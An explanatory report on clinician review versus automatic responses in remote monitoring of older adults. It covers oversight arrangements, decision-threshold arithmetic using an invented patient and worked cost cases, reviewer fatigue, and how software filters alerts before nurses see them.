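# Clinician Review or Automatic Response in the Remote Monitoring of Older Adults

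## How remote monitoring of older adults works, and where a person can decide

In remote patient monitoring, a device collects health readings from a person at home and sends them to a care team or to software for assessment. Nearly a million people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers those aged 65 and over, received it in 2024, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the federal health department. Medicare paid more than $500 million for it that year. Telecare, an older and simpler system, links home alarms and sensors to a response centre. Its most familiar form is a pendant with a button. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025) estimates that about 2 million people in the UK use telecare.

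Both kinds of system produce alerts, the messages that software sends when a reading or a pattern suggests a problem. Often a nurse then works out what the alert means and what to do about it, but the software can also respond by itself, by messaging the patient, changing a dose or calling an ambulance. A single alert involves several decisions, and whether a clinician should review the alert before the software acts depends a good deal on which decision is at stake.

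The measurements depend on the illness. In heart failure, the heart cannot keep up with the body's needs and the kidneys retain salt and water, so services track weight; a litre of retained fluid adds a kilogram. A blood pressure cuff shows whether treatment for high blood pressure is working, or has lowered it so much that the person may faint. A clip on the finger estimates blood oxygen, mostly for people with lung disease. Watches, patches and implanted devices record heart rhythm. Motion sensors in a pendant or watch detect falls. Sensors on walls, doors and beds detect changes in how someone moves about the home, and are useful in dementia because the person doesn't have to wear or remember anything.

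The purpose of remote monitoring is nearly always to catch a decline early enough to treat it at home. Meda and Brennan-Davies (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring and the Need for a New Care Model*, give the typical examples of a slow weight gain that prompts a change of tablets and falling oxygen that prompts early steroids or antibiotics. After a fall, the aim is instead to get help to the person quickly.

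### One alert in six steps

Mrs Pell is an invented patient. She is 82, has heart failure, lives alone, and came home from hospital three weeks ago with a connected scale.

The first step is measurement. She weighs herself on the same scale every morning, after using the toilet and before breakfast, as *Non-Pharmacological Therapy in Heart Failure and Management of Heart Failure* recommends. Twice a week she also answers questions about breathlessness, swelling and tiredness. Her weight is 68.0 kg on Monday and 70.3 kg on Thursday.

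Next the software removes artefacts, meaning readings that reflect something other than the patient's body. A visitor may have stepped on the scale, or Mrs Pell may have kept her coat on. Software can reject an impossible value and ask for a repeat, but missing readings are harder to handle. *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues, 2016) tested alert rules on 91 heart failure patients. It excluded 9 of 24 hospital admissions from the weight analysis because the patients had weighed themselves fewer than three times a week beforehand. Some people probably stop weighing themselves because they feel ill, and a system that treats a missing reading as normal would miss them.

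The software then computes a risk score, a number showing how likely a harmful event is within a stated time. The simplest version is a yes-or-no rule. European cardiology guidelines treat a weight gain of 2 kg or more in three days as a warning, and Mrs Pell has just passed that mark. *Economic evaluation of the TriageHF Plus clinical pathway for device-based remote monitoring* describes a more elaborate score, TriageHF, which combines several signals from an implanted heart device and rates the risk of a heart failure event in the next 30 days as low, medium or high. Developers turned to combined scores partly because single signals had performed poorly. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* describes the OPTILINK HF trial, in which alerts based only on electrical resistance across the chest (it drops as fluid collects) did not significantly reduce deaths and cardiovascular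 admissions.

Confirmation means checking whether the alert reflects a real problem. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Hôpital La Porte Verte in Versailles in which software turns patients' answers into green, orange or red alerts and a nurse then telephones. Suppose a nurse calls Mrs Pell in the same way and learns that on Monday she ran out of her diuretic, the tablet that makes the kidneys shed water. The alert was right, but an automatic message telling her to double her dose would have been useless.

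The remaining decision is how to respond. *Building an integrated cardiogeriatric heart failure pathway for very old adults* (Esser, Maurou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Versailles team's options, which range from advice and blood tests, through a change of treatment or a day-hospital visit, to direct admission. Mrs Pell's nurse chooses an urgent repeat prescription and a second call the next day.

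The last step, action, is separate from the choice because it can fail or stall on its own. Someone has to deliver the tablets, and Mrs Pell has to take them. With pendant alarms, the home-care worker who answers may be anywhere in the district, and *Older People Negotiating Independence and Safety in Everyday Life Using Technology* reports response times from immediate to several hours. When the delay comes from travel, automating the decision saves very little time.

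### Four arrangements

A clinician can stand in four different relations to any of these steps.

Under an approval, or human-in-the-loop, arrangement, the system acts only after a clinician agrees. Under a veto, or human-on-the-loop, arrangement, the system acts by itself while a clinician watches and can stop or reverse the action. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare approval to a gate and a veto to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If a nurse is busy all afternoon, a proposed change to a patient's treatment waits under approval but goes through under a veto. A signature the nurse gives without much thought still counts as approval, as long as the system waits for it.

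Under advance rules, clinicians set the thresholds and the permitted actions beforehand and audit the results afterwards, but none of them sees a given alert before the system acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a similar position "over the loop" and warns that it reveals harm to individuals late. (Baum and Laux would count it as a form of on-the-loop control. It is worth keeping apart here, because an audit next month cannot help the patient whose alert went wrong today.)

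The remaining arrangement involves no clinician. For example, the manufacturer of a fall-detecting watch sets its alert threshold, and the watch contacts a relative or the emergency services. If nobody else decides on the alert either, this is a fully automated intervention, as is an action taken under rules set in advance.

The American Medical Association makes related distinctions for the codes that US doctors use in billing. Its editorial panel revised *CPT Appendix S* in May 2026, and the appendix now defines three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, a clinician must implement or reject each recommendation. Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it starts. Level III software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes. Review at this level typically covers many interventions, so it combines veto and audit.

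One system can use several of these arrangements at once. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out). Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for the driver to veto, though the driver may have adjusted the brake's sensitivity in advance. Mrs Pell's service could work similarly. A rule written by the nurses would trigger a request for her to weigh herself again. The software would book a clinic visit unless a nurse cancelled it. A new diuretic dose would wait for approval, and the fall detector on her wrist would directly alert an alarm centre that employs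 no clinicians.

A service labelled "clinician-led" can involve less clinician review than the label suggests. In the tiered service that Meda and Brennan-Davies propose, software handles most variation in the readings without generating an alert, nurses see the readings that cross a threshold, and doctors see the difficult cases that remain. The nurse's approval protects the patient from a wrong alert, but it doesn't help when the software fails to generate an alert that was needed.

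In most published systems, a person decides whether to act. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, classified 93 systems and found that 67 (72%) only analyse, alert or recommend. Eight could take a care-related action without immediate human confirmation. Only four had reached sustained use, and all four left the action to people. The review covers academic papers, so it will undercount alarms and watches that companies sell without publishing anything about them.

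### Responders who are not clinicians

In telecare, the person who decides is usually not a clinician. When someone in the UK presses a pendant, the signal goes to an operator at an alarm receiving centre, who tries to speak to them through a unit in the home (Centre for Care, 2025). Sweden has a similar system. In the municipality that *A matter of participation?* examined, about 2,500 older residents had alarms. An operator without medical training passed each call to municipal care staff, or alerted the ambulance service if the caller asked for an ambulance. In some countries, community health workers, who are local people with short practical training, do part of this work on home visits.

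Relatives are often the first to be alerted. *Maybe we should talk about it anyway* reports that the alarm may go to a nominated contact, often a daughter. In *Informal Caregivers’ Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare*, 14 of 22 family carers had a service that notified only them, while the other 8 also had a round-the-clock call centre with medical staff. Relatives interviewed for *Indoor and Outdoor Social Alarms* wanted to be there for the older person, but they found the decisions too difficult and preferred that an alarm centre take the call and let them know. Sending data to the family first can also delay diagnosis and treatment when the problem is clinical, according to *Emerging Technologies for Remote Monitoring of Elderly Patients* (DiDonato, Termglinchan and Schulman, 2023).

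Commercial companies may also do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*, reported that Medicare has postponed until 2029 its plan to stop paying for monitoring by such companies. A company may or may not employ nurses to read the alerts, so its involvement alone doesn't determine whether a clinician decides.

The older person also makes some of the decisions. Under the European guideline, patients who gain 2 kg in three days should contact their care team and increase their own diuretic dose. A patient who follows it changes treatment under a rule set in advance, with no clinician deciding that day. Pendant alarms depend even more on the wearer. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* reports why some people over 90 had not used theirs. One kept the pendant on the back of a chair. Others were wearing it when they fell, but either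 chose not to press the button or tried and failed. Automatic fall detection removes the need to press a button, but the person still has to wear the device.

### How to measure whether alerts are right

An alert system's sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags. Its specificity is the share of uneventful cases that it leaves unflagged. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that correspond to real events.

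Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues split their patients' records into two-week periods and checked whether each rule had raised an alert in the two weeks before a heart failure admission. The counts below apply their results for the 2 kg rule to 10,000 two-week periods.

| | Admission at the end | No admission | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 12 | 1,288 | 1,300 |
| No alert | 78 | 8,622 | 8,700 |
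| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

In these data, the rule did no better than chance, because it raised an alert in 13% of the periods before an admission and in 13% of the others. Its sensitivity was 13% (12 out of 90), its specificity was 87% (8,622 out of 9,910), and its positive predictive value was 0.9% (12 out of 1,300).

Only 15 admissions had enough weight readings to count, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Alerts also counted as false whenever the patient stayed out of hospital, even if the patient had real fluid retention that settled at home. Still, the pattern held for the best method in the study, a vest that measures electrical resistance across the chest. It had 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity, but only about 11% of its alerts preceded an admission.

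The reason is that admissions are rare in any given fortnight. If *p* is the share of periods that end in an admission, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

If the vest's figures held in a group where *p* is 10%, perhaps very frail people just out of hospital, about 62% of alerts would be real. The same device can therefore be nearly useless as a trigger for automatic treatment in one population and quite good in another. The share of alerts that are real also affects the people who review them. A long run of false alerts leads to alert fatigue, while a system that is usually right encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting its recommendation without enough checking.

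### Why old age makes alerts harder to read

The patients in that study had a mean age of 63, and the study excluded anyone with moderate or severe dementia. At La Porte Verte, the mean age across heart failure admissions is 87. The study's results may not apply to these older patients, and general frailty is not the only reason.

Older people tend to have several illnesses at once, and the same change can be a sign of more than one of them. Worsening breathlessness and reduced activity can indicate heart failure, which calls for a diuretic, or chronic lung disease, which may call for steroids or antibiotics. Esser and colleagues list infection, dehydration, kidney trouble, medication mistakes and an exhausted caregiver among the other possible causes of a heart failure alert. A diuretic makes dehydration worse, so an alarm that correctly detects a change can still lead to a harmful response.

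Normal readings also differ from patient to patient. An oxygen level that would alarm a doctor in a healthy person can be normal for someone with long-standing lung disease, and beta-blockers, which slow the heart, can hide the fast pulse that usually accompanies an infection. Software can learn what is usual for each patient, and *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2026) favours such personal models over universal thresholds. But a personal baseline takes time to build, and the software can learn to treat a slow decline as normal. Symptoms are also less typical in old age. Pneumonia may show up as confusion or a fall, with no fever and hardly any cough.

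A person with dementia may forget to wear a sensor or take it off, and a deaf person may not hear the nurse's call. The Versailles service lets relatives, home nurses and care-home staff enter answers on a patient's behalf. This keeps frail people in the programme, but the answers then depend on what somebody else noticed.

Mrs Pell has nobody at home to do that. If she doesn't answer the phone on Thursday, she may be in the garden, asleep or without her hearing aid, but she may also be on the floor with no one to open the door.

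## When an automatic response does more good than harm

If Mrs Pell doesn't answer on Thursday, the software could call an ambulance automatically. That would help a great deal if she is on the floor, but if she is in the garden it would waste the crew's time and might lead to a hospital stay she doesn't need. A nurse who checked first would prevent some of the wasted journeys, but checking takes time and money, and nurses sometimes get it wrong. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the alert is right and how much harm and expense each arrangement causes.

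### What the mistakes cost

Prices are easiest to find for England. Jones, Weatherly and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Costs of Health and Social Care 2024 Manual*, give these averages for the National Health Service in 2023/24:

| Item | Average cost |
|---|---:|
| Nurse assesses a patient by telephone | £9 |
| GP assesses a patient by telephone | £19 |
| Ambulance service gives advice by telephone | £66 |
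| Ambulance crew treats the patient at the scene | £327 |
| Ambulance crew takes the patient to hospital | £459 |
| Emergency department visit | £273 |
| Short unplanned hospital stay | £792 |
| Long unplanned hospital stay | £5,134 |

A false alarm costs the health service £327 if an ambulance crew comes, finds nothing wrong and leaves. It costs £732 if the crew takes the person to an emergency department that sends them straight home, and about £1,500 if they spend a short time on a ward first. According to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2025), crews took the patient to an emergency department in 49% of incidents in June 2025 and dealt with 29% at the scene. Those figures cover every kind of incident, and false alarms presumably end at the scene more often.

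For the older person, the financial cost of an unnecessary emergency admission matters less than the harm to their health. Havreng-Théry, Fouchard and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System*, report that more than half of older people who go to a French emergency department spend over four hours there. They list immobility, confusion, malnutrition and incontinence among the consequences of an emergency stay. An unnecessary admission carries the same risks without any benefit. Relatives also lose sleep and make long drives, and these burdens are rarely counted.

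The harm from a missed event is clearest for falls. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* followed 110 people over 90 for a year and recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and couldn't get up. Help came within five minutes in 25 of these falls, but in 40 the person lay on the floor for an hour or more. Twenty people lay there that long at least once, and 12 of them were admitted to hospital because of a fall during the year. After adjusting for age, sex and mobility, the odds of such an admission were about four times as high for these 20 people as for the others who fell (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.3).

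Some of that difference comes from the injury rather than the wait, because a broken hip both keeps a person on the floor and puts her in hospital. But *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* notes that most people who get stuck have only trivial injuries from the fall itself. Doctors mainly find dehydration, hypothermia, infections such as pneumonia, and damaged skin afterwards.

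Faster alerts can remove only part of the delay, because the crew still has to travel. *Re-contact rates with a UK ambulance service following paramedic referral* reports times for 56 patients aged 65 or over. The ambulance arrived an average of 1 hour 19 minutes after the fall, and the longest gap was over eight and a half hours. *National Ambulance Data Full Data to March 2026* (2026), from the association of English ambulance chiefs (AACE), reports response times of under 30 minutes since December 2025 for category 2 calls, which include suspected strokes. Falls without serious injury usually have a lower priority and get a slower response.

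Delay matters much less when an alert predicts something further in the future. In the French system that Havreng-Théry and colleagues studied, home-care aides answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each client every week, and software predicts emergency visits over the next 7 to 14 days. If a nurse reads that alert a few hours late, the delay probably does the client no harm.

The cost of a review depends on what it includes. The £9 in the table covers about six and a half minutes of a nurse's time and comes from a trial of telephone triage for people who wanted a same-day GP appointment. The French service spent €3,460 in a year on nurse time for 60 clients, who generated 66 alerts. That is about €52 per alert, which includes the time the nurse spent monitoring the system in quiet weeks. Software can do a review more cheaply. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested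 Sentinel, an agent built on a large language model that looks through a patient's records before grading a reading. It took a median of 94.5 seconds and $0.34 per reading.

### The rule without a reviewer

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a real event, compared with doing nothing, and let *C* be the cost of acting on a false one. If the system acts on every alert, the average result per alert is

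*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Doing nothing scores zero. Acting automatically is therefore better than doing nothing when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

The rule is much older than remote monitoring. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who developed it for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. Their version of the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*C*), is equivalent and shows that only the ratio matters. If the benefit (*B*) is ten times the harm (*C*), acting is worthwhile once about 9% of alerts are real. If the benefit is a hundred times the harm, 1% is enough.

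*B* is smaller than the full harm of the event, because treatment rarely undoes all of it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the harm is 95 points for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for an unneeded intervention. The benefit of acting is then 80, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

People find it hard to put a number on *B*, but the rule can also be used to infer it from the risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* points out that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A monitoring service can ask its patients and doctors how many wasted ambulance journeys they would accept to get one that was needed. If they answer ten, the threshold is 1 in 11.

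An ambulance visit costs £327 and pays for itself if one call-out in 16 prevents a long unplanned hospital stay. That threshold looks low in financial terms alone, but long stays often begin with an ambulance call-out.

Predictions need more care than detections. A sensor detects a fall that has already happened, but when software correctly predicts a hospital admission, the admission may still happen even if somebody acts. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the outcome twice in such cases, once in the probability and again in the value of acting. Their corrected threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a change of tablets prevents a quarter of admissions and harms one patient in 100 about as badly as an admission would, it does more good than harm when the risk of admission is above 4%. Someone who assumed that the tablets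 prevent every admission would set the threshold at about 1% and treat far too many people.

### What rare events do to the value of *p*

Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation*, checked their model on German trial data. In those data, 0.7% of patient-days fell in the week before a heart failure admission.

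At that rate, 70 of every 10,000 patient-days precede an admission. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 56 of those days. It also flags a fifth of the other 9,930, which produces 1,986 false alerts. Only 56 of the 2,042 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value, *p*, is about 2.7%.

Better sensitivity would barely raise *p*, which would reach only 3.4% even if the test caught all 70 days at the same specificity. Raising specificity to 95% at the same sensitivity would bring *p* to about 10%, enough to cross the 9% threshold for an action whose benefit is ten times its harm.

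Choosing frailer people to monitor also helps. In the French study, where clients had a mean age of about 84, a hospital stay followed 11 of the 66 alerts (17%) and 4 of the 726 visits that raised no alert. The study was small and not randomised, and the company that makes the system was involved in it. Nurses also intervened after 21 of the alerts and may have prevented some admissions, so the share without their help could have been higher than 17%.

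### Adding a reviewer

Now put a clinician between the alert and the action. The reviewer accepts a real alert with probability *s* and rejects a false one with probability *r*. Each review costs *k*, and the delay loses *D* of the benefit on every real event that the reviewer accepts. The average result per alert becomes

*p* × *s* × (*B* − *D*) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *C* − *k*.

Subtracting the score for automatic action shows that review is better when

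(1 − *p*) × *r* × *C* > *p* × [(1 − *s*) × *B* + *s* × *D*] + *k*.

The left side is what a reviewer can save. False alerts are a share 1 − *p* of the total, the reviewer stops a fraction *r* of them, and each one stopped avoids a loss of *C*. The right side is what the reviewer loses. The reviewer wrongly rejects some real events, which then get no response and lose all of *B*. The real events the reviewer accepts get a late response and lose *D*. The service pays *k* for every alert, real or not.

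Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed this kind of comparison for any task in which a person or machine must notice that something has gone wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a similar comparison to decide when an expert should check software that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. Their example assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of danger is worth checking only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds a third, and a prediction of safety is worth checking when that chance exceeds 1%.

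Nurses in remote monitoring usually spend their time on patients whom the software has flagged. That asymmetry suggests that they might do more good by checking unflagged patients, but only if the burden of checking is small. In the heart failure example, 14 of the 7,958 unflagged days (0.18%) precede an admission. If catching one of these is worth 100 units, a reviewer who recognises 90% of them gains an average of 0.16 units per day checked, so routine checks are worthwhile only if the burden of each is less than that. Checking on a patient who has stopped sending readings could easily be more worthwhile.

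Review must also do better than no response, so it has a lower probability limit as well as an upper one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such thresholds for diagnostic tests. Clinicians should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between. In remote monitoring, the reviewer takes the place of the test. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that the middle band disappears if review costs too much. The proof assumes that the reviewer never errs, and mistakes and delay narrow the band further.

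### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are illustrative. In all of them *B* = 100, *s* = *r* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.5, so the reviewer is right nine times out of ten and each review subtracts half a point.

| Illustrative case | *p* | *C* | *D* | Automatic | Reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone call after a heart failure alert | 0.027 | 1 | 5 | +1.73 | +1.71 |
| Ambulance after a heart failure alert | 0.027 | 10 | 5 | −7.0 | +0.8 |
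| Ambulance after a detected fall | 0.5 | 10 | 50 | +45 | +21.5 |

The automatic phone call does more good than harm even though 97% of the alerts are false, because a false one does so little harm. Having a nurse check first makes almost no difference to the score. However, this result depends on the generous assumption that a call achieves as much as any other response. If the call only reminds Mrs Pell to ring the clinic, and she doesn't, *B* is close to zero. With these figures, a call has to achieve at least 36% of the full benefit to be worth making.

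Sending an ambulance on the same alert without review does more harm than good. The gain from real events is 0.027 × 100 = 2.7 and the loss from false ones is 0.973 × 10 = 9.7, for a net loss of 7.0. A reviewer stops nine-tenths of the false call-outs, which reduces that loss to 1.0. The reviewer's mistakes and delay reduce the gain from real events to 0.027 × 0.9 × 95 = 2.3. Subtracting the remaining loss of 1.0 and another 0.5 for the review itself leaves a net gain of 0.8.

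This margin is thin. It disappears if the reviewer rejects only 81% of false alerts instead of 90%, or if a review costs more than about £41, an eighth of the £327 cost of a false call-out. A nurse's telephone assessment at £9 is well below that, but the €52 per alert in the French study is not. The software's accuracy matters more than either the rejection rate or the cost of review. With the other figures unchanged, review is the best of the three choices when *p* is between about 2% and 36%, and the heart failure alerts are only just within that range.

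For a detected fall, half the alerts are real, and the delay for review is assumed to halve the benefit of responding. That assumption is reasonable for a service in which a nurse reads overnight alerts in the morning, and automatic action scores much higher there. It overstates the loss for a service whose operators answer within a minute. But even without any delay, review would score 44 against 45 for automatic action, because the reviewer loses an average of 5 points per alert by rejecting one real fall in ten and gains only 4.5 by preventing false call-outs.

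The fall case also shows that accuracy is the wrong measure, because it counts a wasted journey and a person left on the floor as equal mistakes. Yu and colleagues prove that review makes decisions more accurate whenever the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases under review. Here the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the software 50%, so review makes the decisions much more accurate, but the outcome is still slightly worse.

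An operator can still improve the response to falls, but only by almost never dismissing a real one. With *s* = 0.99 and *D* = 5, review scores 46, slightly more than automatic response. Giving the operator a veto can do better. The software sends the ambulance at once, and the operator rings the person while the crew is on the road and recalls it if she answers and is fine. This eliminates the delay and raises the score to 48.5, minus the cost of the abandoned journeys. The veto scores higher than purely automatic response as long as an abandoned journey costs less than about four-fifths of a completed one.

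### Whose costs, whose benefits

The formula adds up gains and losses as if one person bore them all, but the older person gets most of *B* while the ambulance service bears much of *C*. A company that sells a fall-detecting watch pays for neither the crew nor the hospital. Customers may blame it for a missed fall but would hardly notice the cost of a wasted journey, so for the company *C* is nearly zero and almost any alert looks worth sending. An ambulance service has the opposite incentive. AACE counts nearly 10 million emergency calls answered in England in the latest twelve months, and a crew at Mrs Pell's door can't go to the next caller. The £327 average covers the crew's work but not any harm to that caller from waiting.

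Patients also differ in the threshold they want. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that thresholds can vary among patients and among clinicians, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in their formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it. A patient who dreads hospital might count a false call-out as twice as bad as the ambulance case assumes, which would raise her threshold for automatic action from 9% to 17%. Another patient, who once spent a night on the kitchen floor, may want the ambulance at 3%, so a single setting for the whole service would be wrong for at least one of them.

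### Why the reviewer gets worse as alerts multiply

The worked cases hold *s* fixed, but alert volume probably changes it. Suppose a service watches 500 heart failure patients with the test described above. The test produces about 102 alerts a day, of which about 3 are real. Reviewing all of them at six and a half minutes each takes 11 hours of nursing time. If the service has one nurse on an eight-hour shift, the nurse must either hurry, which lowers *s*, or leave alerts for the next day, which raises *D*.

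This problem can be severe in hospitals. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies in which emergency nurses faced 150 to 200 alarms a shift, 72% to 99% of them false. Home monitoring is calmer, so those figures may not carry over, but the mechanism should. In the ambulance case, review is worse than doing nothing when *s* is below about 0.57, and in tests by Kim and colleagues, individual clinicians recognised only 60% of emergencies.

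A tired reviewer can also approve everything. Then *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, and the ambulance case scores −7.7, which is worse than having no reviewer because the false call-outs still happen and the review adds a delay.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait, and counts that delay against each check. In the model, the reviewer should skip the check when the perceived risk is below a certain threshold. This suggests that *k* is higher than the nurse's wages imply when other work is waiting, so a low-risk alert worth reviewing on a quiet morning may not be worth reviewing on a busy afternoon.

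Even reviewers who aren't tired can do harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes experiments in which people working with an alarm system were worse at telling real events from false ones than the system was alone, because they relied too heavily on their own judgement. Nurses who review the same graph as the software may have no extra information unless they telephone the patient.

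### Groups that an average hides

A service can satisfy the rule on average and still harm some of its patients. Suppose 10% of all alerts are real, just above the 9% threshold for an automatic ambulance. Four-fifths of the alerts come from patients whose alerts are real 12% of the time. The rest come from people with long-standing lung disease, whose alerts are real only 2% of the time because their ordinary oxygen readings trigger the software. The automatic ambulance scores +1.0 per alert overall but −7.8 for the lung patients, and the service would see this only if it scored the two groups separately.

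Software can try to recognise patients unlike those it learned from and refer them to a person. Yu and colleagues added a similar check to their river model. At ten unfamiliar river stations it flagged every case, so everything went to review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers never made mistakes or ran out of time. A monitoring service that moves from 65-year-olds to 90-year-olds could also find every case being referred for review.

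Dementia changes several terms in the formula. Among the people over 90 who fell, those with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of lying on the floor for an hour or more (with a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 31). Unrequested help therefore benefits them more than it benefits the average faller. They may also tell a telephone operator that they are fine when they aren't, which lowers *s*. They also tend to fall again. In the UK ambulance study, 14 of 15 patients with dementia needed the service again within six months. If the threshold were set for the average patient, these people would be left waiting for a review that is less likely than usual to be correct.

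## How software filters and ranks alerts before a clinician sees them

Before a nurse sees any alerts, software has usually discarded some readings, grouped others and ranked the rest. When it discards a reading, the decision to do nothing for that patient is fully automated, even in a service where a nurse must approve every action.

If the software drops a real alert, the nurse can't tell, because the screen looks the same as on a quiet day. The patient may go into hospital a week later, and nobody will connect the admission with the missing alert unless someone goes back through the data. Sending an ambulance to someone who is fine is an easier mistake to notice, because the crew finds out on arrival.

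FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, describes one such failure in a Philips service that receives heart recordings from patients at home. Technicians review events in the recordings and pass the serious ones to the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, some events never reached the technicians, including pauses in the heartbeat and dangerously fast rhythms that the algorithm had correctly identified. The regulator knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. The FDA recall record traces the problem to a disabled analysis step.

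### Removing artefacts

The least controversial filter removes readings that don't reflect the patient's body. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* (Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The 98 patients had just gone home from a Copenhagen hospital after an acute illness. Their median age was 66, and about half had chronic lung disease. Each wore up to three sensors, and the researchers ran the same recordings through three sets of rules.

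With no filtering, the median was 74 alerts per patient per day. Artefact removal reduced it only to 67. Adding rules about how severe a change was and how long it lasted reduced it to 5. (In a trial in Valladolid, by contrast, about 95% of alerts from wearable devices were technical, and software closed them automatically.)

Even cleaning a signal involves clinical judgement. The Copenhagen team represented each five-minute window by its highest oxygen reading. This removes false dips caused by hand movement, but it can also remove a real dip that lasts two minutes.

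Machine learning can filter heart rhythm alerts. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) studied 445 Scottish patients, with a mean age of 67, who had a small recorder under the skin. After the service switched on the filter in May 2025, the filter hid 1,007 of 3,516 potential alerts from staff. Some recordings bypass the filter, such as those linked to symptoms and those showing more than an hour of atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes).

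Staff saw 1,752 fewer alerts than in the year before, so the filter accounts for only about 57% of the drop. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether any patients were harmed. In addition, 104 patients' recorders lost their connection at times, which also reduces alerts. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* reports that similar filters from several manufacturers removed 42% to 73% of false alerts and kept 96% to 99% of true ones for atrial arrhythmias.

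### Waiting to see whether a change lasts

Most of the reduction in Copenhagen came from duration rules. The idea is that a mild abnormality does harm only if it continues, while a severe one needs attention at once. These are some of the rules:

| Reading | Level | Minimum duration before an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 92% or lower | 60 minutes |
| Blood oxygen | 88% or lower | 10 minutes |
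| Blood oxygen | 85% or lower | 5 minutes |
| Blood oxygen | 80% or lower | 1 minute |
| Heart rate | Above 130 | 30 minutes |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 90 | 30 minutes |
| Systolic blood pressure | Below 70 | A single measurement |

Alerts for oxygen saturation at or below 92% fell from a median of 16 a day to none. Many of the earlier alerts probably came from people with lung disease, for whom 92% can be normal.

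Sigvardt and colleagues say their study can't show whether the rules also removed real signs of deterioration. Only three patients had a serious event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before these events, the unfiltered system produced 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the filtered system produced 0, 3 and 8, so one patient deteriorated without an alert. All three unfiltered counts were well below the median of 74 for an ordinary day, and counting alerts wouldn't have identified these patients under either system.

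Van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, give a rough idea of what happens when a system waits longer before raising an alarm. They replayed recordings from 39 surgical patients in hospital, who had 18 complications between them. The original system raised an alarm after 14 minutes of abnormal readings. Extending this to 24 minutes cut alarms from 0.49 to 0.25 per patient per day, but the share of complications with a relevant alarm fell from 61% to 50%, which meant missing two more of the 18. In hospital, a nurse might notice the problem anyway, but Mrs Pell lives alone.

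### Comparing patients with their own past

A fixed threshold applies the same limit to every patient, and vital signs vary more at home than in a hospital bed. Wilkes, Kramer and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital Is Not the Home*, therefore recommend limits based on each patient's usual readings. They cite a study of 28 hospital patients receiving a cancer treatment that can set off a dangerous immune reaction. An alarm based on each patient's normal temperature detected signs of the reaction a median of 184 minutes earlier than standard nursing care, compared with only 22 minutes earlier for a fixed temperature limit.

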